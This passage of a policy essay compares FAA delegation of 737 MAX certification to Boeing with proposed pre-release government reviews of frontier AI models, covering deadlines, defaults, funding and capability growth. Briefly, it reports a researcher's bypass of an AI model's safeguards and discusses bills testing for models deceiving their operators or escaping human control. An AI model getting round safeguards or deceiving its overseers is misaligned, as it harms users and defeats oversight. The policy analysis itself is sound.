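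Evidence conflicts on whether this pressure affected the 737 MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted reports of undue pressure on unit members who worked on the aircraft. The inspector general found signs of pressure in the unit during the same period, but Insurance Journal reported that none of those problems directly concerned the 737 MAX. No investigator has shown that a unit member approved MCAS because of a manager's threat.

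FAA employees felt pressure too. In a survey of the agency's safety staff, described in a draft report dated February 2020, 43 per cent of respondents thought the FAA delegated too much to industry and 49 per cent believed nobody would address safety concerns. Just over a third said fear of retribution was one reason employees did not report problems.

The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists. Managers overruled specialists who objected to a change in lightning protection on the 787. They also accepted Boeing's design for the 737 MAX's rudder cables, which debris from a broken engine could cut, although specialists wanted better protection. Neither dispute involved MCAS, but both show that keeping a decision inside the FAA did not guarantee that the agency's experts would make it.

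### Four investigations

The four main reviews had different purposes and powers. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) published the last of them in February 2021, an audit of how the FAA had certified the aircraft and supervised Boeing's unit.

| Review | How it worked | View of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, October 2019 | Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators examined the flight controls | Safe in principle, but the FAA was too little involved with MCAS |
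| Special Committee, January 2020 | Five aviation experts interviewed the FAA, Boeing and others, without trying to find fault | Appropriate and effective, and the FAA should keep it |
| House committee, September 2020 | Democratic staff collected about 600,000 pages of records and interviewed employees | Excessive, and it weakened the FAA's oversight |
| Department of Transportation OIG, February 2021 | Auditors examined the FAA's guidance, processes and oversight | Boeing's unit was not independent enough, and the FAA's oversight was weak |

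The Special Committee and the inspector general both concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The Special Committee took this as support for the system, while the House committee took it as evidence against it, because an aircraft type that complied with the rules had crashed twice in five months. The House committee drew the better inference about how the FAA handled MCAS, but two crashes can't show that delegation usually fails.

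The House committee's evidence is the strongest on what people at Boeing knew, because it includes internal emails and test results. Its report, written only by the majority party's staff, is also the most critical. The Special Committee defended delegation mainly by citing the general safety record and the opinions of people who worked within the system. It did not investigate the crashes or evaluate any aircraft system, so it could not test whether delegation had contributed to the failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review has the best technical analysis, although its members had limited time and access, and its recommendations did not require unanimous agreement.

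### Would more FAA reviewers have caught the fault?

The FAA kept responsibility for approving MCAS for most of the project, so the simplest argument against delegation, that the agency let Boeing approve its own software and never looked at it, is wrong. The investigators described four problems, which more reviewers would have helped with to different degrees.

**Conflict of interest.** Some members of Boeing's unit noticed the danger. One asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In 2016 a member raised concerns about repeated activations and faulty sensor data but did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not properly address the concerns. Replacing the unit's members with FAA staff might have caught the fault, because the agency would have known about these concerns and could have withheld its approval. But FAA managers could still have overruled their staff.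 Hiring more people to audit the unit would have helped less, since auditors mostly see finished paperwork and not the arguments that came before it.

Boeing's safety assessment described an old version of MCAS, so having more FAA engineers rely on it would not have revealed the changes. In *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*, Gates (2021) reports that the agency relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes and that Boeing did not include MCAS. In a January 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training board about the system. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

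Regulators in Europe and Canada also reviewed and approved the 737 MAX before the crashes. This is only weak evidence that additional reviewers would have missed the fault too, since foreign regulators rely partly on the FAA's work. A duty to report every change to a critical system would have been more useful than extra staff. But the FAA's flight-test pilots already knew that MCAS had changed, so the agency could also have discovered the problem if those pilots had talked to its certification engineers. Engineers with fewer projects would have had more time for such conversations.

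The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, so under the rules for amended designs nobody had to reconsider them, even though MCAS could now move the stabilizer in response to a false reading. Boeing had analysed a combined failure of both sensors and rated it catastrophic. It did not update that analysis when it added MCAS, so it missed that one bad sensor had become much more dangerous. More reviewers would probably have missed this too if each had checked a separate part. The FAA needed someone to consider the sensors, the software and the pilots together.

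The Special Committee asked experts whether a completely new certificate would have made the aircraft safer, and all of them said no. Their answer is hard to accept in full. Because the 737 MAX was certified as an amended design, the rules allowed the FAA to excuse Boeing from installing a modern crew-alerting system on grounds of cost and difficulty, and it did. Such a system might have reduced confusion in the cockpit, although it would not have stopped MCAS from activating. The committee itself recommended that the FAA look more closely at how changes interact with the rest of an aircraft.

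Of the problems in the certification, the FAA's lack of expertise is the one that more reviewers would have helped most, if they had the right skills. Besides the shortage of engineers in its Boeing office, the FAA had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people use machines. Nobody designed tests of how pilots would cope with MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood the system, they would probably have demanded a special analysis of its unusual use of the stabilizer, which would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' controls. The panel also thought that greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

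These judgements were made in hindsight, and they hold only if the reviewers would have received accurate information. But the panel included certification specialists from several countries, and a competent engineer who knew that a single sensor could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees would have had an obvious reason to object. The fault was not especially hard to find for someone who had the current design and a reason to examine it.

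Delegation contributed to the approval of the flawed design but was not enough to cause it alone. It left important knowledge with Boeing's employees and gave the FAA's engineers less practice in judging such systems. But even if the FAA had made every compliance finding itself, it could still have approved the same aircraft if it had relied on Boeing's outdated safety assessment. A few experienced FAA engineers who had access to the current design and were required to reassess MCAS after each change would have been more likely to find the fault than a much larger staff checking the documents Boeing submitted.

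## The FAA's retaking and return of authority since 2019

After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA took back one of the tasks it had delegated to Boeing, the final check on each new MAX. It began returning this task in September 2025 and finished in July 2026. Meanwhile, Boeing's ODA unit kept its authority to make findings about the company's designs, although Congress tightened the rules for it.

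### The grounding and the individual checks

The MAX stayed on the ground for 20 months. When the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, airlines had 387 of the aircraft and Boeing had about 450 more built but undelivered, according to Fortune (2020). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), by the committee's Democratic staff, puts Boeing's costs from the crashes and the grounding at more than $20 billion.

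Airlines had to install new MCAS software, retrain their pilots and reroute some of the wiring to the stabilizer. The wiring had played no part in either crash, but the second review of the aircraft raised concerns about the wiring's shielding. The Congressional Research Service summarises a December 2020 report by the Senate committee's majority staff, who found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during that review.

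The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022 because of production quality problems. In 2020 the FAA promised to review in person every MAX built since the grounding. At 38 aircraft a month, the production limit the agency later set, that comes to about 456 reviews a year, plus the 787s.

These checks could not have prevented the two crashes, because the fault was in the approved design. But the FAA could take back the inspection of finished aircraft much more easily than the judging of designs, because its Boeing office still had so few engineers.

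### The 2020 act

Congress kept delegation, but under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, the FAA has had to approve each new member of an ODA unit since January 2022. The agency has 30 days to decide, and the nominee can start work during that time if the company has safeguards that the FAA has approved. If the agency then rejects the nominee, it must review everything that person did for the unit, so letting nominees start early avoids delays but can add to the FAA's workload.

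The act also restored some of the direct contact between the FAA and company engineers that had disappeared under ODA. The FAA must assign its own specialists to advise the units at large manufacturers, and neither the agency nor the company may stop them from talking to unit members. An engineer in a unit who has doubts about a design can therefore raise them with the FAA directly instead of relying on a manager to pass them on.

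Several of the disclosure rules closely match what went wrong with MCAS. A manufacturer must tell the FAA about any software an aircraft needs for its handling to comply with regulations, how its automated systems can fail, and which failures could be hazardous or catastrophic. It must keep disclosing this information as it learns more. When it proposes a significant change to an existing airliner, it must submit a new safety assessment with the data and assumptions behind it. Assumptions about how fast pilots respond must rest on test results or other technical evidence, and the FAA may not delegate a safety assessment until it has checked those assumptions.

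A company that conceals safety-critical information faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is no more than the discount Boeing had promised Southwest per aircraft. The act also banned discounts tied to pilot training, which probably reduces the motive for concealment more than the fine does.

To protect unit members, Congress made it illegal for a supervisor to harass or threaten them, or to give them other work that interferes with their duties for the FAA. Supervisors who break this rule face civil penalties, and the company must investigate complaints and report its conclusions to the FAA. A 2024 law added ethics training for unit members, according to Counsel Stack's *49 U.S.C. · Chapter 447*.

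The act also addressed pressure inside the FAA by banning bonuses to employees for meeting certification deadlines. Congress had taken nearly the opposite approach with the FDA's user fees.

Almost all of these safeguards gave the FAA more to do. The act authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep technical experts, but Congress still had to appropriate the money. At an assumed $200,000 a year each, it would pay for 135 people across the whole agency. In December 2021, the Senate Commerce Committee found that the FAA had missed the September deadline for reviewing whether it had enough qualified staff. Some of the committee's evidence came from seven whistleblowers who were already critical of the system, but the finding about the deadline does not depend on their accounts.

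### The expert panel of 2024

The act gave the FAA 30 days to convene an expert panel on ODA at airliner manufacturers, but the agency took over two years. The panel first met in March 2023, with members from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and companies with their own ODA units. In February 2024 it published its findings on Boeing in the *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, after reading more than 4,000 pages of company documents and conducting over 250 interviews.

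Boeing separated the management of its ODA unit from its design engineers in 2021. The panel agreed that this reduced opportunities to interfere with unit members, but found that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. In practice, some engineers in the unit still reported to their old supervisors. Supervisors who influenced an engineer's pay and career also helped audit that engineer's work for the FAA. Some members described changes in their managers' behaviour, or unrequested new assignments, after someone raised concerns about interference.

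Many employees also doubted that Boeing's system for reporting safety concerns was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded and resolved the concerns raised with managers. It calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4 per cent of executives' annual bonuses for 2022.

FAA staff described cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting either. Experienced people were leaving both the FAA and Boeing, and the panel doubted that either was doing enough to keep them.

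According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the panel made 53 recommendations, 44 addressed to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both, and the FAA accepted all of them in September 2024.

The panel's evidence shows that employees feared retaliation, but not how often retaliation happened or whether it changed any finding about an aircraft. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some employees before their interviews, which may have made them more guarded. The company also gave the panel no measurements to show whether its reforms to the unit were working. Still, the interviews took place more than two years after Congress banned interference, so the ban had not been enough to reassure people whose pay still depended on Boeing.

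### The door plug and the production cap

Seven weeks before the panel reported, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, though nobody died. The plug covers an opening that some airlines use as an emergency exit. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed it for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it in place.

The approved design included the bolts, so a better design review would not have caught the fault. The FAA's checks on each finished aircraft did not catch it either. The FAA had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019, so it had cleared this one itself, although Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) implies that Boeing lost that power because of this accident. By the final check, the cabin lining hid the place where the bolts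 belonged, so an inspector on the assembly line would have had a better chance of noticing that they were missing.

The FAA then limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. It also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including the one behind the Alaska accident, according to Fortune (2025). The production limit is a much stronger sanction than the fines because Boeing earns its money by delivering aircraft. At 38 a month, Boeing would build 108 fewer aircraft a year than at the 47 a month it was aiming for in 2026.

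That figure overstates the effect of the cap alone, since Boeing might not have been able to build so many aircraft without it. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, told a hearing in April 2025 that he would not raise output until production was stable. The FAA later eased the limit, but by September 2026 problems with making wings had slowed Boeing's efforts to stabilise production at 47, as dpa-AFX's *Boeing erwartet weitere Verzögerungen bei 777X* reports. By then Boeing's own factories, rather than the cap, seem to have been limiting its output.

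### Why the new models were late

Three Boeing airliners went through certification under closer scrutiny after the crashes, and all were years late. The dates in the table come from Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7* (2026), ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026), Jalopnik's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*, and Bloomberg's *Boeing Shares Fall as Company Sees 777X Tests Spilling Into 2027* (2026).

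| Aircraft | Earlier milestone | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX 7 | Certification programme began in 2018 | Certified on 3 August 2026 |
| 737 MAX 10 | First flight in 2021 | Certified in October 2026 |
| 777X | First flight in January 2020 | Not certified, and about seven years late |

Boeing's own designs caused some of the delay. The anti-ice system on the MAX's engines could overheat and damage the engine casing. Boeing asked the FAA to exempt the MAX 7 from the relevant safety rules, withdrew the request after the door-plug accident, and had to redesign the system for both the MAX 7 and the MAX 10.

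The 2020 act also added work. Investing News Network's *U.S. FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, largest member of 737 MAX family* relays Boeing's statement that certifying the MAX 10 took tens of thousands of pages of documents, more than 2,000 hours of flight and many hours of formal meetings with the FAA. Boeing exaggerates when it calls the MAX 10 the first airliner certified "to the full extent" of the act, because in 2022 Congress exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10 from the act's requirement for a modern crew-alerting system. In exchange, Boeing had to improve how the MAX handles false angle-of-attack readings and let pilots silence false warnings.

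Delay also postponed these safety improvements for the rest of the fleet, because the deadlines for adding them depended on when the FAA certified the MAX 10. The deadline for existing aircraft is now October 2029, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.

A shortage of FAA staff probably slowed some of the work, but there is little evidence of how much. By mid-September 2026, Boeing had finished the MAX 10's flight tests and the FAA was still checking the documents. The FAA issued the certificate within about six weeks, so this last stage can't explain a delay of years. Boeing may have waited longer for reviewers at earlier stages, particularly while the FAA was working out how to apply the new law.

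The latest delay to the 777X has a clearer cause, a seal in its General Electric engines that wears out too soon. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Boeing 777-9 впервые поднялся в воздух ещё в 2020 году* (2026), Boeing can't get permission for one set of flight tests, on how far the twin-engined aircraft may fly from the nearest suitable airport, until General Electric has completed its certification plan for the engine. Hiring more FAA reviewers would not fix the seal. In September Boeing still expected to deliver the first 777X in 2027, but by November Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* was reporting that certification was heading for another delay.

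### How Boeing got the certificates back

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June. From 29 September it again let the company issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks, according to the FAA (2025). Virginia Business' *FAA restores Boeing's self-certification for 737 Max, 787* (2025) notes that the production cap of 38 MAX aircraft a month was still in force.

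The main condition for returning more authority to Boeing was that production quality remained good whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that its findings on production quality over the previous eight months had been comparable in the weeks when Boeing issued certificates and the weeks when the FAA did. From 20 July Boeing could issue the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA will continue to inspect and audit production and check that aircraft match their approved designs. It will also assess Boeing's safety culture, which it defined in 2025 to include employees' freedom to report problems without fear of retaliation.

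Alternating weeks was a much better test than comparing Boeing's record before and after the change. Both sets of aircraft came from the same factories over the same months, and the week determined who checked each one. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, so its staff may have been more careful than they will be once the comparison ends. Neither announcement gives defect rates or a threshold that Boeing had to meet. Similar results could also mean that both sets of inspectors missed the same hidden faults, as the FAA had missed the faulty door plug.

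The FAA's best argument for returning the final check to Boeing is that its inspectors can now spend more time watching critical stages of assembly, where they might see a missing bolt. That benefit depends on the agency keeping those inspectors on the factory floor instead of cutting their posts. Boeing's current ODA runs until the end of May 2028, when the FAA will have to decide whether to renew it.

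## Review periods for frontier AI models

The United States has a voluntary review period for frontier AI models. An order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days. Members of Congress have proposed compulsory reviews, some with deadlines. These proposals raise the same questions about overload and default rules as the laws on drugs, chemicals and reactors.

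### The June 2026 order

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* covers models with advanced abilities in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If the model will, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

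The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, and the public may have to wait longer. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer that hands over its model ten days before the planned release is still within the order's terms, whereas the FDA and the EPA get their full review period for every application.

The order sets no rule for late reviews, charges no fee and provides no new money for reviewers. It also rules out using the programme to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, but a May draft already excluded licensing.

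The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of concerns about American competitiveness. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), however, describes the final text as nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May. The accounts could both be right if the review period was one of the few changes to the leaked draft, or if the 90 days came from an earlier draft.

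Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline. In *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Semafor expected it to resemble the government's existing evaluations and noted that companies outside the briefings might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed that the framework was final but did not describe it. CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it by 10 September.

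This secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the system works. GAO could measure delays at the FDA and the EPA because it knew when companies had applied and when the agencies had decided. For AI models, outsiders would need to know how many the government has received, how long each review took, and whether it ended before the model's release.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

Ten days after the order, the government stopped two models by other means. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June as a public version of its Mythos model, with safeguards against using it for hacking. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

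On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used export controls to require a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

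The government acted after an Amazon researcher reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the company also said the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models.

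In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again but did not exempt Fable 5. The same day, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

The licence requirement applied "until further notice" and set no deadline for review, so the default was to wait. Its legal basis is doubtful because people use these models over the internet and the company normally ships nothing abroad. Reddie calls export controls a blunt tool for this purpose.

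If the government really had approved Fable 5, it reversed itself within three days. Its testers had either missed the bypass or thought it acceptable. More time might have helped them find it, but far more people look for weaknesses in a model after its release than work on any review team. Even with a good review before release, regulators therefore need a procedure for problems that appear later, as the FDA does for drugs already on sale. A law could state when officials may suspend a model and how quickly they must then decide whether to let it return.

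### Testing capacity in the United States and Britain

The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026).

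CAISSI has also lacked stable leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of its parent institute has also been its acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear politics could affect the centre's findings, while others think the arrangement could bring it more influence and money.

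At an assumed $200,000 a year each, $10 million would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing. If developers submitted 20 models a year, the centre could spend at most $500,000 on each. If each review took 30 days, fewer than two would be open at once on average, but developers often release models at about the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on 22 September. The government can also do more than CAISSI's budget suggests, because the NSA has its own experts and a classified budget.

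A House discussion draft from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Even if Congress appropriated the money, the centre would need time to recruit and train reviewers, as the FDA did after 1992.

Reviewers also need tests, which take time to develop. The centre and the company Scale AI announced a partnership in February 2025, and its first test came out about 20 months later, in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale kept the questions from AI developers because models can learn the answers to widely available tests. This justifies keeping the questions secret but doesn't explain why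 the centre stopped publishing results.

Britain's AI Security Institute could relieve some of the pressure, but it has lost access to some American models. Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before the launch on 1 September. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. A senior US official called this the policy for every new frontier model. The companies did not confirm to ITPro that they had received the request. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

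If each country needs 30 days to test a model, testing takes 30 days in parallel and 60 days in sequence. A developer that will wait only 30 days will release the model before the British test. The American request may protect sensitive information about what a model can do, but it also makes the British institute, which has eight times CAISI's budget, wait for CAISI to finish.

### Three bills on compulsory testing

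Three bills would require some testing. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (S. 5616) in December 2024. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938) in September 2025. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

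| | S. 5616 | S. 2938 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | New office in the Commerce Department | Energy Department | NSA |
| Review clock | 90 days | None | 30 days, plus one possible extension of 30 |
| Default rule | Not stated, but only a formal ban blocks release | None, because there is no clock | Developer may release the model |
| Staff and money | $50 million and up to 50 staff hired outside civil service rules | No funding clause | No new staff or money reported |
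| Progress | Lapsed in January 2025 | Sent to a Senate committee | Sent to two House committees |

Under S. 5616, a developer would test its own model using the new office's evaluation and submit the results. Section 5(d) would let the office choose whether to review them. If it did, it would have to finish within 90 days of accepting the developer's notice. It could then ban the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The developer could ask for a second review and appeal to the commerce secretary, each with another 90-day limit.

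An overloaded office could have chosen to review only the most worrying models, as the EPA could with chemicals before 2016. But the bill did not expressly require developers to wait for a decision, either during the 90 days or afterwards. The Commerce Department could have set timetables by regulation, but without them, a developer that had submitted its results could apparently have released the model while the office was still reading them.

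S. 2938 has stricter entry requirements but does not require a model to pass its tests. Developers would have to join the Energy Department's testing programme and hand over their code, training data and model on request, or pay at least $1 million for each day they broke the law. The department would send them a report on the risks, but a developer that cooperates could release its model whatever the results. However, the bill does not define when a developer has done enough to count as taking part. It also sets no deadline for testing, so if the department insisted on finishing its tests before release, the developer could wait indefinitely.

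The American AI Security Act is closest to ordinary permit-based review. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before release and generally could not release it until they had followed the agency's recommendations. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the NSA would examine whether the model could help someone launch a cyberattack or build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

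The bills also differ in the dangers they cover. Hawley's programme would test for deception of a model's operators and for loss of human control, while S. 5616 barred the office from requiring tests for anything beyond its listed threats. Even a fast, well-staffed review under S. 5616 could therefore have passed a model prone to deceiving its operators. Both Senate bills define release as giving access outside the company, so neither would limit internal deployment.

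Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so S. 2938 and the American AI Security Act will have to be reintroduced if they do not become law by 3 January 2027. In November, Gottheimer was already discussing what the next Congress could pass.

### When the clock starts and stops

Under S. 5616, the review period would have begun when the office accepted a developer's notice. This protects reviewers from incomplete applications, which took up years of the FDA's time before 1992. But an overloaded office could delay acceptance and still report that it met every deadline. A separate deadline for accepting or rejecting the notice would prevent this. The FDA allows 60 days for this step for many new drugs, twice as long as the whole review under the June order. An AI office would need to check within a few days that the model runs and the documents are complete.

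Under the June order, the time the government has to review a model depends on the developer's planned release date. The developer therefore controls when the review starts and ends, and can shorten it by finishing the model late. A compulsory system could avoid this by counting the review period from the day reviewers get full access.

Reviewers can save time by starting before a model is finished, and the order lets developers approach the government about models still under development. Preparing tests and computer access early is useful for any model. Early test results are less reliable because later training can change the model's behavior, so reviewers would have to repeat the important tests on the final version.

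Stopping the clock matters more when the review period is short. A week spent waiting for a developer to answer a question uses almost a quarter of a 30-day review. S. 5616 required developers to supply extra material on request but did not stop the clock while the office waited for it. If the model can go ahead when reviewers miss the deadline, a developer may benefit from answering slowly. But if reviewers can stop the clock whenever they like, the deadline no longer limits them. The NRC's rule of stopping the clock only when the applicant is at fault is a better approach, as long as reviewers must put each request in writing and restart the clock when they receive the answer.

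The American AI Security Act allows only one extension, which at least limits the review to 60 days. But the NSA might come to treat 60 days as the normal period, since extending a review is easier than finishing one. Congress could discourage this by requiring the NSA to give reasons for each extension, as it did with the EPA, though some reasons might have to remain classified.

### What counts as a new model

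A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, but developers can change an AI model after release by training it further, giving it new tools or altering its safeguards. If every change needs a 30-day review, even a larger agency would soon have a backlog. If only completely new models need one, a developer can release a modest version and then add dangerous abilities without review.

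The American AI Security Act would require another review after a "substantial modification". The House discussion draft defines a similar term, "material modification", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Much of the reviewers' workload will depend on how regulators interpret these terms.

S. 5616 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if they were available in the United States and either general-purpose or designed for certain dangerous fields. Developers can count operations themselves, so they would know in advance whether the law applied. But a more efficient method could produce an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, and the bill would have required the commerce secretary to recommend any changes to the definition only every two years.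 The June order instead uses a model's measured abilities, which are more closely related to the danger, but its threshold is classified, so developers may have to ask whether their models have crossed it.

Neither approach is enough by itself, because a model can become more dangerous without any new training if its developer weakens its safeguards or someone finds a way around them. The amount of computing used in training and the model's measured abilities without safeguards would both stay the same. The dispute over Fable 5 concerned the safeguards that Anthropic had added.

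The 737 MAX had a similar problem, because Boeing gave MCAS more power over the stabilizer without updating the system's safety assessment. AI developers could report every change to a model's safeguards or to what it can do without human approval, and reviewers could then decide which changes needed a full review. Reading the reports would require some staff, but far fewer than reviewing every update.

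### If the deadline passes

The American AI Security Act would let a developer release its model if the government missed the review deadline. A shortage of reviewers would therefore lead to unreviewed releases instead of a queue, as under the EPA's old rule. Even one missed deadline could matter a great deal, because a single model can have hundreds of millions of users.

The best argument for this release default is that officials could otherwise block a model by doing nothing. The Trump administration had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If developers had to wait indefinitely for a decision, officials could punish a company without giving a reason that a court could examine. Under the default, officials who want to block a model must make a decision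 that the company can challenge.

A rule that makes developers wait for a decision would better protect the public when reviewers are overloaded, and it might be easier to operate for AI than it was for chemicals. Companies filed hundreds of notices a year with the EPA before 2016, while a narrow definition might cover only a few dozen AI models. Congress could limit political abuse by letting developers ask a court to order a decision once the deadline had passed. Courts may take longer than the review itself, though, so this would do little to protect a company whose model will soon be out of date.

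Congress could also choose different defaults for different kinds of release. If the review period ran out, a developer could give the model to vetted partners but not yet to the public, as Anthropic was able to do with Mythos 5 in late June. The case for waiting is stronger when the developer plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, whereas Anthropic could switch off models on its own computers.

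### Paying for reviews

S. 5616 would have funded the new office with $50 million from taxpayers. S. 2938 would give the Energy Department new duties but no money for them, though the department would have to tell Congress what a permanent system might need. The riskiest combination is an unfunded review and a rule that allows a model's release if the review isn't finished in time.

User fees could pay for a much larger programme. A charge of $4 million per model, about what the FDA charges for a drug application with clinical data, would raise $80 million a year from 20 models, roughly the British institute's budget. The fee would hardly affect a company like Anthropic, which was valued at more than $900 billion in June 2026, but a smaller developer might need a waiver like those the FDA gives small drug companies.

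The drawback is that a few developers would pay nearly all the fees. If one paid for five of the 20 reviews and then stopped submitting models, the programme would lose a quarter of its income. Such a developer would have influence even if its fee did not depend on the result. An annual charge on all large developers, set by Congress without negotiation, would provide steadier income than a fee for each model. Hourly fees like the NRC's would reward developers for submitting complete evidence, but would also charge them for the extra time inexperienced reviewers take.

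### How much AI improves during a review

A review that seems short for a drug or a reactor can be long for AI. The research organisation METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. If this length doubles every d days, it grows during a review of t days by a factor of

2^(t/d).

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in May, using tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. METR's figures from January 2026 were 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the period since 2019. The table shows how much the result depends on the period chosen.

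| Review period | Used in | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | June 2026 order | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 60 days | American AI Security Act, with extension | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 90 days | S. 5616 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 months | Standard FDA drug reviews | 11 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| 18 months | NRC reactor reviews | 71 | 23 | 6.9 |

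The current rate is hard to measure because the tests are too easy for the best models. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks, and in March 2026 it corrected an error that had inflated some recent results. The longer periods in the table also assume that the trend continues for many months. And task length doesn't measure danger, since a model could become much better at long programming projects without improving as much at designing weapons.

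These factors measure a lag, not how much the review slows development. If every model waits 30 days and developers keep working, the factor stays at about 1.2 however long the system operates.

In practice, models arrive one at a time. Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months, each with twice the time horizon of the last. With a 30-day review, the public has the older model for the first month of each cycle and the newest model for the other three. With an 18-month review, the developer would have finished four more models by the time the reviewers decided on the first, and would have little reason to release the one they had approved. NuScale had the same problem with its first certified reactor. Reviewers who needed that long would have to let the developer reuse most of the evidence from earlier models for each new one, or approve the developer's safety procedures instead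 of individual models.

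## Delegated safety review in AI

Reviewers can approve a developer's safety procedures instead of each model, but only if somebody checks that the developer follows them. In AI, the developer or someone it has chosen does most of that checking. This resembles the FAA's reliance on Boeing's ODA unit, except that the FAA could refuse a certificate and delegated part of that power to Boeing. AI models don't need a US agency's approval before release, so the government has no such power to delegate or take back.

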